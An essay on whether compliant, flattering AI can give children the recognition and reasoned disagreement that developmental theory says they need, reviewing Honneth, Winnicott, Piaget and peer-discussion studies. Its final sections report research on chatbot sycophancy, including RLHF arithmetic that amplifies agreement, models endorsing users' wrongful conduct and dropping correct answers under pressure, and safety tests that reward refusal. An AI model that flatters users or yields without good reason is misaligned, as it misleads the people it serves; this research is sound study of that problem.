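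The German philosopher Axel Honneth combined Mead's psychology with Hegel's early writings. In *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition* (1995), he distinguishes three forms of recognition, each of which supports a different attitude people can have towards themselves.

| Form of recognition | What other people acknowledge | Attitude to oneself that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Love, including friendship and family ties | a person's needs and feelings | self-confidence, or trust in one's needs and feelings and in expressing them |
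| Rights | a person's standing to make claims and take responsibility | self-respect |
| Esteem, also called solidarity | a person's abilities and contributions to a community | self-esteem |

Love comes first in a child's life, and Honneth argues that self-respect builds on the confidence it provides. Love is also the form of recognition that depends most on particular people, because nobody can decide to love everyone. Rights apply much more widely but come with duties. Following Hegel and Mead, Honneth holds that people can see themselves as having rights only when they know what they owe to others. If a child owes an AI nothing, she isn't learning what she owes to others by talking with it, even if it treats her politely.

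In *Autonomy, Vulnerability, Recognition, and Justice*, Anderson and Honneth (2005) argue that autonomy depends on self-trust, self-respect and self-esteem. A person must be able to weigh reasons and also be willing to rely on the result. A girl who doesn't trust her own feelings will have trouble telling what she wants. If she thinks her opinion counts for less than everyone else's, she may drop it as soon as somebody frowns, and if she thinks nothing she does is worth much, she has little reason to pursue plans of her own. People acquire these attitudes through relationships in which others recognise them, and can lose them when those relationships go wrong. This is largely a claim about causes, and it would be weakened by evidence that many people who had received little recognition were just as autonomous as everyone else. Rival accounts of autonomy put less weight on relationships.

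### Why other people have to resist and survive

Love, respect and esteem all look like kinds of approval, and a flattering chatbot supplies approval at any hour. The argument therefore depends on showing that approval counts only when it comes from someone who could have refused it. Otherwise, such a chatbot might be an excellent partner for a child. Hegel tries to show this with the figure of the lord. For children, Honneth relies on the British paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott.

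In Winnicott's account, as Honneth presents it, newborns can't tell themselves apart from their caregiver. Comfort arrives when the baby wants it, so the baby feels as if it creates that comfort. After some months, the mother (Winnicott's usual example of a caregiver) returns to her other concerns and lets the baby wait. By about six months, babies can read sights and sounds as signs that care is coming, which helps them bear a short absence, but they also begin to notice that they don't control their mother.

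The baby then hits, bites and kicks its mother. Winnicott saw these attacks as an unconscious test of whether she belongs to a world that wishes can't change, whereas earlier psychoanalysts had put them down to frustration. If she neither takes revenge nor withdraws her love, the baby discovers that she exists in her own right, and can begin to love her as a separate person. *The Use of an Object* (Winnicott, 1969) distinguishes between relating to an object, which might exist only in a child's fantasy, and using one, which requires the child to find it real.

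A mother can survive her child's attack without putting up with everything. Honneth describes her as a person capable of resistance, and points out that her refusals may have caused the tantrum. If she always gave in, the child would have little reason to stop believing that it controlled her.

The psychoanalyst Jessica Benjamin suggested that these scenes are an early form of Hegel's struggle for recognition. Honneth adopts the suggestion and adds that the mother also has to learn to see the child's wish to hurt her as the child's own and opposed to her interests, which already means treating the child as a separate person. Benjamin used the same model to explain sadism and masochism in adults. In such relationships, one partner holds on to a fantasy of total control and the other to a fantasy of total dependence, and the two fantasies fit together so well that neither partner changes.

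This is weak evidence about ordinary children. Winnicott wrote that his ideas about the use of objects arose from his clinical work, and Benjamin's come from the study of disturbed relationships, so both infer from patients what must have happened in infancy, and infants can't be asked to confirm it. Honneth does cite better evidence that early bonds matter, such as René Spitz's observation that babies who lost their mothers' care became severely disturbed even when their physical needs were met. But that shows that babies need affection, not that they need resistance. Studies of how older children argue with parents and friends are more direct evidence.

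A chatbot does well on one half of Winnicott's test, because it can take a great deal of abuse without retaliating. In one of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, adolescents insulted chatbots to see how they would react, which is close to what Winnicott thought babies do. The chatbot will usually be as friendly as ever the next day. But insults can't harm it as an attack could harm a mother, who also has her own reasons to object. A child who attacks her can find this out. If the chatbot also gives way whenever the child insists, the child meets no resistance.

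### Why a compliant AI might not be able to recognise anyone

Put together, these ideas suggest the following argument.

1. Acknowledgement is recognition only if it comes from someone with a standpoint, meaning interests or judgements that don't simply follow the wishes of the person who receives it.
2. A person can rely on such acknowledgement only if the other would object, or withhold it, when that standpoint called for it.
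3. A compliant AI either has no standpoint or never asserts one.
4. So a compliant AI cannot give recognition on which a child can rely.
5. Children need such recognition to develop the self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem on which their autonomy depends.
6. So children cannot get something they need from a compliant AI.

The conclusion is modest, because a child who can't get recognition from an AI may get plenty of it from people. The third step also combines two reasons, that the AI has no standpoint and that it never asserts one, and either can be true without the other. Hegel's bondsman has a standpoint but doesn't dare to assert it. Robovie, the robot that protested on its way to the closet, asserted one claim after another, though its words came from a script and a hidden operator. If the problem is that the AI never asserts a standpoint, developers could at least partly solve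 it by training the AI to disagree, but if the problem is that it has none, that training would only produce a better imitation of recognition.

In *Digital loneliness*, Jacobs (2024) argues that a companion app can detect a user's mood and respond warmly but cannot recognise her, because it is not a subject with a standpoint of its own. In Jacobs's view, the user gets an illusion of recognition and is really talking to herself. Jacobs expects this to ease the feeling of loneliness while leaving her as isolated as before. But Jacobs allows that someone who has withdrawn from other people might practise conversation with a companion, and compares this limited use to wearing a cast until a bone has healed. The paper is about loneliness in general and mentions children only in passing.

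Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, also hold that present chatbots have no standpoint, but they focus on what users do to themselves. On their account, respecting someone means accepting that this person can make demands on you. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, a man is standing on your foot. You can demand that he move, without appealing to his kindness, and by doing so you treat him as someone who can understand a demand and make demands in turn. They argue that users who grant this authority to a chatbot, which can't grant it in return, place themselves beneath it.

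They illustrate this with the legend that the Roman emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse Incitatus a consul and have the senators take its advice. They see a milder form of the same humiliation in earnestly asking a chatbot for advice about one's family, and a more serious one in treating a companion app as a friend. Joking with a toaster is harmless, but it would be different if someone insisted that you thank it and sound sincere.

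The lord takes recognition without giving any, while these users give it and can get none back. A child can be in both positions in one afternoon, ordering a speaker to change the song and then asking a chatbot whether she was wrong to be angry with her sister. Van der Rijt and colleagues don't think a plain command, such as a request for the weather forecast, threatens anyone's dignity. They are more troubled by users who treat the chatbot with the courtesy they owe to people. Someone worried about habits carrying over to people would be more concerned about the commands. On the paper's account, an AI that pushed back would probably make things worse. The paper criticises helpdesk chatbots that ask customers why they don't try talking to the chatbot first, because the question can be read as the machine demanding a justification that nobody owes it.

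The paper is about duties that moral agents have towards themselves, not about children, and it is hard to apply to the youngest children. A five-year-old who makes up stories with an animated panda has hardly taken on any such duties. Her politeness to the panda may also be closer to the joke with the toaster than to the senators' deference.

### Teddy bears, imaginary friends, pets and parents

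If the argument about compliant AI is too broad, it also applies to other partners that seem to do children no harm. Four such partners differ in whether they have a standpoint and whether they object.

| Partner | Standpoint of its own | Objects to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | no | no |
| Imaginary friend who disobeys | no | yes |
| Pet | yes, within limits | sometimes |
| Parent of a newborn | yes | hardly at all, at first |
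| Compliant AI | probably not | no |

A teddy bear is much like a compliant AI, yet few people think that teddy bears damage children. *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* (Winnicott, 1953) traces how babies go from putting a fist in their mouth to becoming attached to a teddy bear, a doll or another toy. Children love these toys and also maul them. Honneth explains that the toy partly stands in for the mother, whom the child can no longer control, so the child keeps some of the illusion of power while learning what the world is like. But children can lose themselves in this kind of play only if they trust that their mother will go on caring for them. The bear gives no recognition, but the child doesn't need it to, because someone else does.

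Winnicott thought that adults silently agree never to ask a child whether she made up the object she loves or found it in the world. It is easy to leave this question unasked with a bear, but an AI toy can raise it by telling a child that it loves her or missed her. If she asks whether this is true, she may get an answer.

Some children have an imaginary friend who refuses to come when called or spoils their games. The friend has no point of view except the one the child gives it. Mead would say the child is practising someone else's role, which he thinks is how a self begins. This practice can teach her to expect a refusal and think of a reply, but it can hardly teach her what anyone else thinks of her. Her example suggests that an objection can have some value even without a real point of view behind it. If a child gains something from a refusal she invented, she might also gain something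 from one programmed into an AI, and she has less control over what the AI will say.

Pets have a standpoint of their own. A cat that doesn't want company leaves, so when it settles on a child's lap, the child has some reason to feel chosen. A dog needs food and walks even when the child would rather do something else. But a pet can't give or ask for reasons. The dog in Mead's example defends its bone without any idea of a right to it, and for the same reason no dog can respect a child's rights or admire her essay. So a pet gives a child something like the love in Honneth's scheme, but neither of the other two forms of recognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defining recognition as mutual makes it hard to say whether some animals can take part in it, and from what age children can. A compliant AI is nearly the opposite of a dog, since it can discuss the essay at length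 but has no needs that the child must accommodate.

The parent of a newborn is the hardest case for the argument. In the first months, a devoted parent does almost everything the baby seems to want, yet it would be odd to say the parent fails to recognise the child. Honneth traces love back to this early relationship. A partner can therefore comply almost completely for a time and still give recognition. So the second step of the argument must be about what the partner would do if there were reason to object, not how often it objects. A parent could refuse, and before long will start to let the baby wait. Winnicott thought that the child's growth depended on this gradual withdrawal. A companion app makes no similar change unless its developers plan one, so it may be as accommodating to a girl of twelve as it was when she was nine.

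### Whether a child loses anything

*What's Wrong with the Master?* disputes Hegel's original argument that the master defeats himself. He does so only if he wants complete independence or recognition from an equal, and plenty of masters may want neither. The paper quotes Frantz Fanon, who wrote about racism and colonialism and observed that the master he had in mind laughs at the slave's consciousness and wants only work from him. The paper argues that such a master does wrong because he dominates another person, whether or not he also frustrates his own aims.

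Many children who use chatbots are more like Fanon's master, who wants work from the slave, than Hegel's, who wants recognition. They want help with homework rather than company, and for that purpose a chatbot's failure to recognise them is no more a flaw than a calculator's. And if mastery is wrong because it involves domination, there is nothing wrong with giving orders to a machine that has no moral standing.

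A defender can accept both points, because the argument is about what children need, not whether they behave badly. The paper concedes that masters miss out on healthy relationships, citing Plato's remark that a tyrant never tastes true friendship, but adds that they may not want any. That may settle the matter for an adult, but a child's needs depend less on what she wants. A seven-year-old may need to eat vegetables and sometimes lose at cards even if she doesn't want to. Whether she needs recognition to become an autonomous adult is a question about development, and she could need it even if she would much prefer the speaker that always plays her song.

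Others think the argument sets too high a standard for recognition. Brinck and Balkenius (2020) propose a deflationary account, in which people and robots can recognise each other in a much weaker sense than Hegel's. *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"* (Juchniewicz, 2024) discusses Nolen Gertz's related argument that, at the start of Hegel's story, the other party only has to "appear to be a consciousness". Gertz's main example is the American soldiers in Iraq who treated their bomb-disposal robots as buddies. Some of them risked their lives to save one. If appearance is enough, the Robovie experiment suggests that a machine can already produce it, at least for 15 minutes.

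Juchniewicz concludes, however, that recognition between people and machines never goes both ways at once. A soldier who risks his life for a robot recognises it, but it doesn't recognise him, and a child needs to receive recognition as well as give it. The thin recognition a child gets from an AI that responds closely to what she says may still encourage her to put her feelings into words, which is part of what Honneth calls self-confidence. It is much harder to see how an AI could support her self-respect. On Juchniewicz's account, people come to see a machine as an other partly because it resists them, so a compliant AI is less likely to be seen that way.

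A child who gets plenty of recognition from people might lose nothing by also talking to a flattering chatbot. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom *What's Wrong with the Master?* cites, pointed out that masters can recognise one another as equals while they all keep slaves, so none of them lacks recognition even though their slaves can't give them any. The same reasoning would apply to a girl with attentive parents and a friend who argues with her. Another philosopher, Thakkar, replies on Hegel's behalf that without mutual recognition a master still can't have real authority over his slave. That may be true, but Thakkar says explicitly that it isn't a claim about the master's psychology, so it gives no reason to think that the girl's sense of herself will suffer.

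Much then depends on how much recognition a child gets elsewhere, which varies greatly. In the Internet Matters survey, vulnerable children were more likely than child users in general to say that using a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Some of these children may have few people who take their side or argue with them. A chatbot's approval is more likely to replace recognition from people for those children, though it may also be the only encouragement they get on a given day.

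## What children learn from disagreement

Recognition theory's reasons for thinking that a self might need resistance from other people come mostly from philosophy and clinical work. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied ordinary children, beginning by watching them play marbles. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he distinguished two kinds of relationship. In a relationship of constraint, one person sets the rules and the other obeys out of respect for authority, as small children often do with adults. In a relationship of cooperation, two people of about equal power have to agree because neither can give the other orders.

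Piaget thought that a child who only obeys comes to see rules as fixed. Through games with other children, she learns that people make rules and that the players can change them if they agree, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Moral Judgment*. Simply Psychology's *Piaget’s Theory of Moral Development* gives the ages at which he thought ideas of fairness change. Until seven or eight, children let adults decide what is fair. From about eight to eleven, they insist on strict equality, even against an adult's wishes. From about eleven or twelve, they accept that it can be fair to give more to someone who needs more.

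Piaget credited much of this change to other children, because arguments with adults tend to end too soon. A girl who disagrees with her father usually gives in because he has more power, and then she no longer needs to work out who was right. Another child can't make her give in and may not give in either, so the two of them need reasons. Piaget worried about relationships in which the child always yields. A compliant AI always yields to the child, which ends the argument just as early, so by this standard it isn't the child's equal either.

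The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg kept Piaget's view that moral reasoning develops in a fixed order and that dealing with peers helps it develop. In his scheme, young children judge an act by whether it brings punishment or reward, older ones by what other people and society expect, and some people eventually by principles of their own. According to Macmillan's *Children's Moral Values*, experience with peers helps children in middle childhood move beyond the concern with punishment and reward. Gasser and Malti (2012) describe Kohlberg's idea of a "moral atmosphere", in which a child's behavior depends on the norms of friends and peer groups as well as on the child's own reasoning.

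The psychologist Elliot Turiel found that even young children don't treat all rules alike. They might say that calling a teacher by her first name would be fine if the school allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. The strict test that Kahn's team used in the Robovie study comes from this research. They add that Turiel's findings count against Kohlberg's idea that a single structure underlies all moral thinking, but concede that Turiel's approach has had trouble explaining how moral reasoning changes with age.

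Turiel's work narrows the premise about push-back. If a four-year-old already knows that hitting is wrong regardless of what the teacher says, she can't have learned it from years of negotiating with equals. She may have learned it from seeing what happens when somebody gets hurt. Lumen Learning's *Influences on Moral Development* discusses how other people's responses help children tell moral rules from conventions. A boy who snatches a toy sees its owner cry, but when he eats with his fingers he only hears about table manners. Arguments with peers could still teach children what to do when fairness, custom and their own wishes conflict.

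### A robot that obeys every order

Kahn and colleagues end their paper by imagining an eight-year-old boy whom a robot looks after every day after school. He considers it one of his best friends. He tells it to bring him a glass of water, then to play cards, then to play the game he wants. The researchers ask whether a robot that does all this would create a master-servant relationship, and whether it would remove the "essential tug and tussle of peer interaction" that Piaget, Kohlberg and Turiel considered central to moral development. They point out that no child obeys every command from another child, and wonder whether the robot should "push back" too.

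The worry about masters and servants concerns the attitude the boy learns, while the worry about tug and tussle concerns the practice he misses. A designer could deal with one and leave the other untouched. If the robot required him to say "please" before it fetched the water, he might become less bossy, but he would still always get to choose the game, and so would miss that practice however polite he was.

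The experiment couldn't answer either question, because no child met an obedient Robovie and the researchers didn't follow up with the children. Kahn and colleagues are also uncomfortable with the alternative, because a robot that objects to unfair treatment claims a moral standing that they doubt it can have. They say they have "no easy answer".

### A dispute over a line

A quarrel between two nine-year-olds, Ana and Ben, illustrates what the boy might miss. They are hitting a ball back and forth across a chalk court. Ana's shot lands on the line and she claims the point, but Ben says it was out. They never agreed on a rule about lines, and both want to keep playing.

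Ben won't give Ana the point just because she wants it, so she needs a reason he could accept. She says a ball that touches the line has touched the court. Ben replies that he lost a point on a ball like that ten minutes ago, and she was happy to take it. Ana had forgotten this. Now she has to look at her rule from his side, where it seems to apply only when it helps her. She offers to replay the point she thought she had won and to count line balls as in for both of them from then on, and he agrees. When Ben hits the line a few minutes later, she has to stick to the rule even though she loses the point.

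Ana has also come across Turiel's distinction without knowing it. Ben would have accepted either rule about lines, because the choice between them is only a convention, but he wouldn't have accepted a rule that changed depending on who had hit the ball.

Suppose that Ana plays against a robot instead, and that it gives way as soon as she objects.

| What Ana has to do | With Ben | With an AI that yields at once |
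|---|---|---|
| Say what she wants | Yes | Yes |
| Give a reason the other player could accept | Yes, or the game stops | No, saying "it was in" is enough |
| Find out how the other player sees it | Yes | No, the AI drops its view |
| Offer or accept a compromise | Yes | No, she already has the point |
| Keep to the rule when it costs her | Yes, because Ben will remember | Only if she wants to |

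Only the first step is left, and an AI that refused every request wouldn't bring back the rest. An ordinary video game's rules are fixed, so a child has to follow them even when she is losing, but she can't persuade the game and it has no side of the story to tell. If an AI asked Ana why the ball should count, she would have to give a reason again. But if it then accepted any reason, she would soon learn that bad reasons work as well as good ones.

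Many children would handle the disagreement less sensibly than Ana and Ben. The bigger child might take the point, or one of them might go home. Piaget's account assumes that the children are roughly equal and both want to keep playing. When either condition is missing, a quarrel with another child can be as one-sided as a quarrel with an adult.

### Friends and mothers compared

*The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning* (Kruger, 1992) tested whether children reason better after a discussion with a friend than after one with an adult. Kruger recruited 48 girls, averaging 8.6 years old, from Girl Scout troops in Atlanta and randomly assigned half to talk with a friend and half to talk with their mother. Each girl first discussed a story about fair sharing with the experimenter. Then she and her partner discussed two similar stories without the experimenter.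 They were told to continue until they agreed on the best solution. Finally, the experimenter interviewed the girl about one more story.

Kruger scored the girls' reasons, not their solutions, on a scale from 10 to 50. Sharing with Sally "because she's a girl" earned the lowest score. After the discussions, the average score rose from 32.8 to 35.3 among girls assigned to friends and from 32.0 to 32.5 among those assigned to mothers. The advantage of talking to a friend was moderate in size and only just statistically significant. The final interview came straight after the discussions, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasted.

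The conversations themselves differed more clearly. With a friend, girls commented unprompted on the other person's idea in 12% of their turns, for instance by saying that it might get the little girl in the story into trouble. With their mothers, they did so in only 3% of turns, and more often explained their own ideas in answer to a question. *Transactive Discussions With Peers and Adults* (Kruger and Tomasello, 1986) had already found that girls of 7 and 11 reasoned about ideas in a larger share of their turns with friends.

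Adults could be useful partners too. Among the girls who talked with their mothers, those in pairs where both freely commented on each other's ideas reasoned much better afterwards (a correlation of 0.60). Friends who only clarified their own ideas, without responding to the other's, tended to do worse. Discussions in which the mother asked and the daughter answered had no connection with later reasoning, although Kruger allows that they might help over a longer period. A chatbot that only asks "And why do you think that?" may therefore be a poor substitute for an argument.

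Other results fit the premise less well. Among the friends, a pattern in which the girl asked questions and her friend answered them predicted better reasoning, while mutual comments did not. A chatbot will answer as many questions as a child asks. However, the question-and-answer pattern was rare, and Kruger defined the styles after looking at the data. Kruger also counted extending or rephrasing a partner's idea as a comment, as well as criticising it, so a chatbot that enthusiastically built on a girl's plan could score highly as a partner without ever disagreeing.

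Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello (2019), in *Children's reasoning with peers and parents about moral dilemmas*, counted disagreement separately. They asked 72 German children, aged 4 and 6, to discuss stories with either another child or their mother. In one story, two boys promise each other to stay on the see-saw until lunch, and then a third asks for a push on the swings. One boy keeps his promise and the other goes to help. Each pair had to divide five gemstones between the two boys, so they couldn't reward both equally.

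| | Age 4, with a peer | Age 4, with mother | Age 6, with a peer | Age 6, with mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the child's reasons that challenged the partner | 48% | 7% | 33% | 4% |
| Share of the child's reasons given without a question | 98% | 24% | 88% | 51% |
| Average number of remarks per pair on the task | 24 | 84 | 20 | 80 |

Children argue much more freely with each other than with their mothers, at an age when Piaget thought they mostly deferred to authority. But the mothers kept the discussion going much longer. Since each peer pair contained two children, the figures from Mammen and colleagues imply that a six-year-old gave nearly seven reasons on average when talking to their mother and fewer than two with a peer. Many mothers, but none of the peer pairs, also suggested a way out of the dilemma, such as giving the boy a push and then going back to the see-saw.

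Mammen and colleagues didn't test whether the children learned anything. They describe a 1991 study by Walker and Taylor, who found that parents gave more complex explanations to children whose moral reasoning was more advanced. The explanations may have helped the children, or the parents may have fit what they said to each child, as the mothers in the gemstone study did. Good conversation with a parent seems to involve this kind of adjustment, and a conversation partner can adjust to a child's level without adopting the child's opinion.

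### Teenagers who argue with their mothers

Allen, Chango and colleagues (2012), in *Predictors of Susceptibility to Peer Influence Regarding Substance Use in Adolescence*, followed 157 teenagers from about age 13, along with their parents and close friends. They observed the teenagers talking with their mothers, and measured how far each teenager's use of alcohol and drugs moved towards the friend's. Those who had shown little autonomy in these conversations, and had received little support, were later more influenced by their friends.

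According to PsyPost's *Teens who express own views with mom resist peer pressures best*, teenagers counted as arguing well if they tried to persuade their mothers with reasons instead of pressure, whining or insults. They disagreed about such things as grades, money, household rules and friends. Allen calls the family "a training ground" for negotiating with other people, according to the University of Virginia.

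When a teenager and her mother disagree, the teenager does much of the pushing back. She can practise persuading only if her mother has a view of her own, listens, and might change her mind but hasn't yet. If a chatbot apologises and agrees after one sentence, the teenager gets no practice at persuading, however often she contradicts it.

Allen's team didn't assign teenagers to mothers, so the link may have other causes. A calm, articulate girl might argue well at home and refuse a drink at a party without having learned one from the other. Eysenck, in *Moral Development*, notes that twin studies trace part of the differences in moral development to genes, which mothers and daughters share. *Beyond susceptibility* (2020), which also followed 157 adolescents, over one year, complicates the picture further by linking better relationships to more openness to a close friend's influence. Such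 openness isn't always a weakness, and much depends on what the friend is doing.

The benefits of speaking one's mind also seem to depend on where a teenager lives. *Autonomy and Adolescent Social Functioning*, a study of 131 adolescents, reports that in low-risk families, teenagers who expressed more autonomy got on better socially. In high-risk families, teenagers who did so got on worse, and relationships were better where mothers restricted autonomy more. Allen and Loeb (2015), in *The Autonomy-Connection Challenge in Adolescent Peer Relationships*, suggest that in dangerous surroundings it may be safer for parents to grant autonomy later. They also stress that the parents of teenagers who do well with their peers let them disagree in reasonable ways, which isn't the same as letting them do whatever they like.

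### Friction that helps and friction that hurts

The social psychologist Anat Perry applied this idea to AI in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science*. It accompanied *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues found through experiments that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict. Perry writes that "Social life is rarely frictionless, because people are not perfectly attuned to one another", and argues that this friction has value, in a passage reproduced in Relational AI's *Convergence*. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry said that flattering remarks make users feel good and that people aren't really aware of the danger.

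Perry's idea of friction is broader than disagreement. If a friend laughs at something a girl meant seriously, the girl has to explain herself and the friend may have to apologise, even though they haven't disagreed. A partner who never argues might therefore still give a child useful friction by misunderstanding her, if the misunderstanding matters to both of them. A smart speaker that plays the wrong song hardly provides this, because the child just repeats the title. The commentary is an argument, though, and doesn't show that children who meet less friction develop differently.

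Many kinds of conflict do children no good. Eysenck reports that children's moral development benefits when parents explain how an action could harm someone, and suffers when parents rely on their power. Allen and Loeb describe research in which teenagers with psychologically controlling mothers were more likely to follow their peers into risky sex and substance use. Teenagers whose parents had marital problems, and who presumably saw plenty of disagreement at home, showed less autonomy and less warmth with their own friends a year later.

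Disagreement from friends can also be harmful. When a fourteen-year-old turns down a cigarette and her friends keep insisting, they are disagreeing with her and holding to their view. Allen and Loeb point out that popular teenagers are more likely to drink and to commit minor offences, because their peers reward it. A chatbot that simply accepted the girl's refusal would be better for her in that situation. So the value of a partner's objections depends on whether the partner gives reasons and lets the other person answer them.

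Diana Baumrind, an American psychologist, argued from the 1960s onwards that children do best when parents combine warmth with firm demands and explain those demands. Children did less well with strict parents who showed little warmth, and with affectionate parents who asked very little of them. Much of the later research supports this, though most of it is correlational and the pattern may not hold equally in every culture. A companion app that flatters children resembles an affectionate parent who asks for nothing. An app that only contradicted them would be no better, because it would resemble a cold, strict parent.

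Children also differ in how much firmness they need. Lumen Learning summarises work by Grazyna Kochanska, who found that gentle discipline did most to develop conscience in fearful children, while a close and responsive relationship with the parent mattered more for bolder children. A timid child may need a conversation partner who lets her finish before disagreeing with her.

The evidence best supports reasoned disagreement within a friendly relationship, with a partner who has a view, explains it, and gives it up when the child offers a good enough reason. It doesn't support opposition for its own sake or show that the partner has to be another child. In Kruger's study, mothers whose daughters could criticise them were also effective partners.

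It is much less clear how much disagreement children need. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with franker models, but they measured people's willingness to take responsibility and make amends, not how children develop. Kruger, Mammen and Allen studied children or teenagers, but didn't include a partner who always gave in. The idea that such a partner might do lasting harm to a child's development is therefore still largely inferred from the good that other partners do. Small amounts of the right kind of contact may help a lot. Kruger found a difference after one discussion of two stories, and Allen and Loeb describe an American programme in which teenagers typically did about 20 hours of voluntary work over a school year and met weekly with an adult to talk. It cut school failure and teenage pregnancies by around 60%. If so little contact can make such a difference, a child who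 quarrels with her brother every day may already get all the practice she needs, even if her chatbot is very agreeable.

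## How often conversational AI agrees, complies or objects

The third premise is that the AI children use seldom pushes back, though it sometimes does. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a user who asked the company's chatbot, Claude, whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The model Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. An earlier model had changed its answer when the user objected. Another user wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked Claude Mythos Preview to estimate their intelligence from it. The model declined because it had too little information to judge.

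Chatbots can therefore disagree. How often they do depends a lot on what counts as disagreement, because they can give a child at least five kinds of response.

| Response | What the child says | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying a command | "Play it again" | Plays the song again |
| Agreeing with a false statement | Insists that 7 times 8 is 54 | Apologises and accepts 54 |
| Validating conduct | Admits reading her sister's diary because her sister was being secretive | Tells her that anyone would have been curious |
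| Refusing on safety grounds | Asks how to buy alcohol at 14 | Declines and suggests talking to an adult |
| Objecting on its own behalf | Calls it stupid | Protests that this is unfair |

Smart speakers are designed to obey commands, and doing so involves no flattery. Early research concentrated on agreement with false statements, which is the easiest of the five to measure because testers can check the reply against a known answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces this work back to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Validation of conduct, as in the diary case, has no known answer, so testers have to compare a chatbot's verdict with people's verdicts.

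A chatbot that keeps refusing a request is pushing back, but such refusals usually concern a short list of dangerous subjects. They won't help the girl see the diary from her sister's point of view. A company can also make its chatbot's refusals more reliable without making it more frank. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18 more consistently than an earlier model did, but this doesn't show whose side it takes when a teenager complains about a friend.

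Child-safety tests for AI models often reward refusals. *CAREBench* (2026), for example, counts a reply as appropriate if the model refuses, calms the situation or redirects the user. For *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. The researchers criticise existing tests for assuming that refusal is the right response. A model that scores very well on safety might therefore still be poor at arguing a point with a user.

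Robovie objected on its own behalf on the way to the closet, and none of the tests described below measures that kind of objection. The premise is easier to defend in a weaker form. When users tell their own side of a quarrel, chatbots approve of what they did more often than other people would, and chatbots too often give way when users keep pressing without offering a better reason.

### How training can reward agreement

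Developers commonly train chatbots using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, raters see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, while penalising it for moving too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic.

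They use two standard formulas. The first, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The other describes the best result the final step could reach. For a choice between two answers it comes to:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(score gap / penalty weight)

Suppose a boy writes that he was right to leave a friend out of a game, and the chatbot can either agree or ask how the friend felt. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The score gap that reproduces this split is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Before training, the model gives each answer half the time, so the odds of agreeing are 1 to 1. Training with a penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies those odds by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The chatbot then agrees about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred the question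 40% of the time.

How often the chatbot agrees depends heavily on the penalty weight. At a weight of 1, it would agree 60% of the time, which is how often the raters preferred agreement. At 0.5, it would agree 69% of the time, and with a much weaker penalty it would agree almost always.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The chatbot has only two possible answers, and every version of each gets the same score.
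- The raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model learns them without error.
- Training reaches the best possible result, which real training only approximates.
- The starting model is evenly split.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would bring it to about 37%. More generally, Shapira and colleagues point out that training changes a model little if it is confident of its own answer whatever the user believes. Training can also reduce agreement. If 60% of raters had preferred the question about the friend, the chatbot would have ended up agreeing less than 2% of the time, by the same arithmetic. In their own experiments, however, Shapira and colleagues often found reward models that scored agreement above correction.

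Preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, these models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate example conversations. After this stage, the models already scored at least 92% as high on three tests of sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

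*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 published stages of five model families. Models trained only to predict text seldom dropped an answer because the user objected, but every model with further training did so. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the text-predicting models they tested gave up correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. Such models continue a text instead of holding a conversation, so the result may depend heavily on how the testers set up the exchange.

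Both studies used open models, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots don't publish the intermediate stages of their models' training. The arithmetic shows that preference training can make a model flatter users, but not that it causes most of the flattery, so changing what raters reward might not be enough to remove it.

### Taking the user's side

Cheng and colleagues' work on flattery and repairing conflicts prompted Perry's commentary on friction. The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers gave them three sets of messages and had another language model classify the replies.

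One set contained 3,027 requests for advice. People had endorsed the advice seeker's action in 39% of cases, and the models' average endorsement rate was 48 percentage points higher. Another contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the writer's conduct in 51% of them. The last set had 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these.

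The Decoder reproduces a post from the forum by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that when a park has no bins, visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and described it as unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

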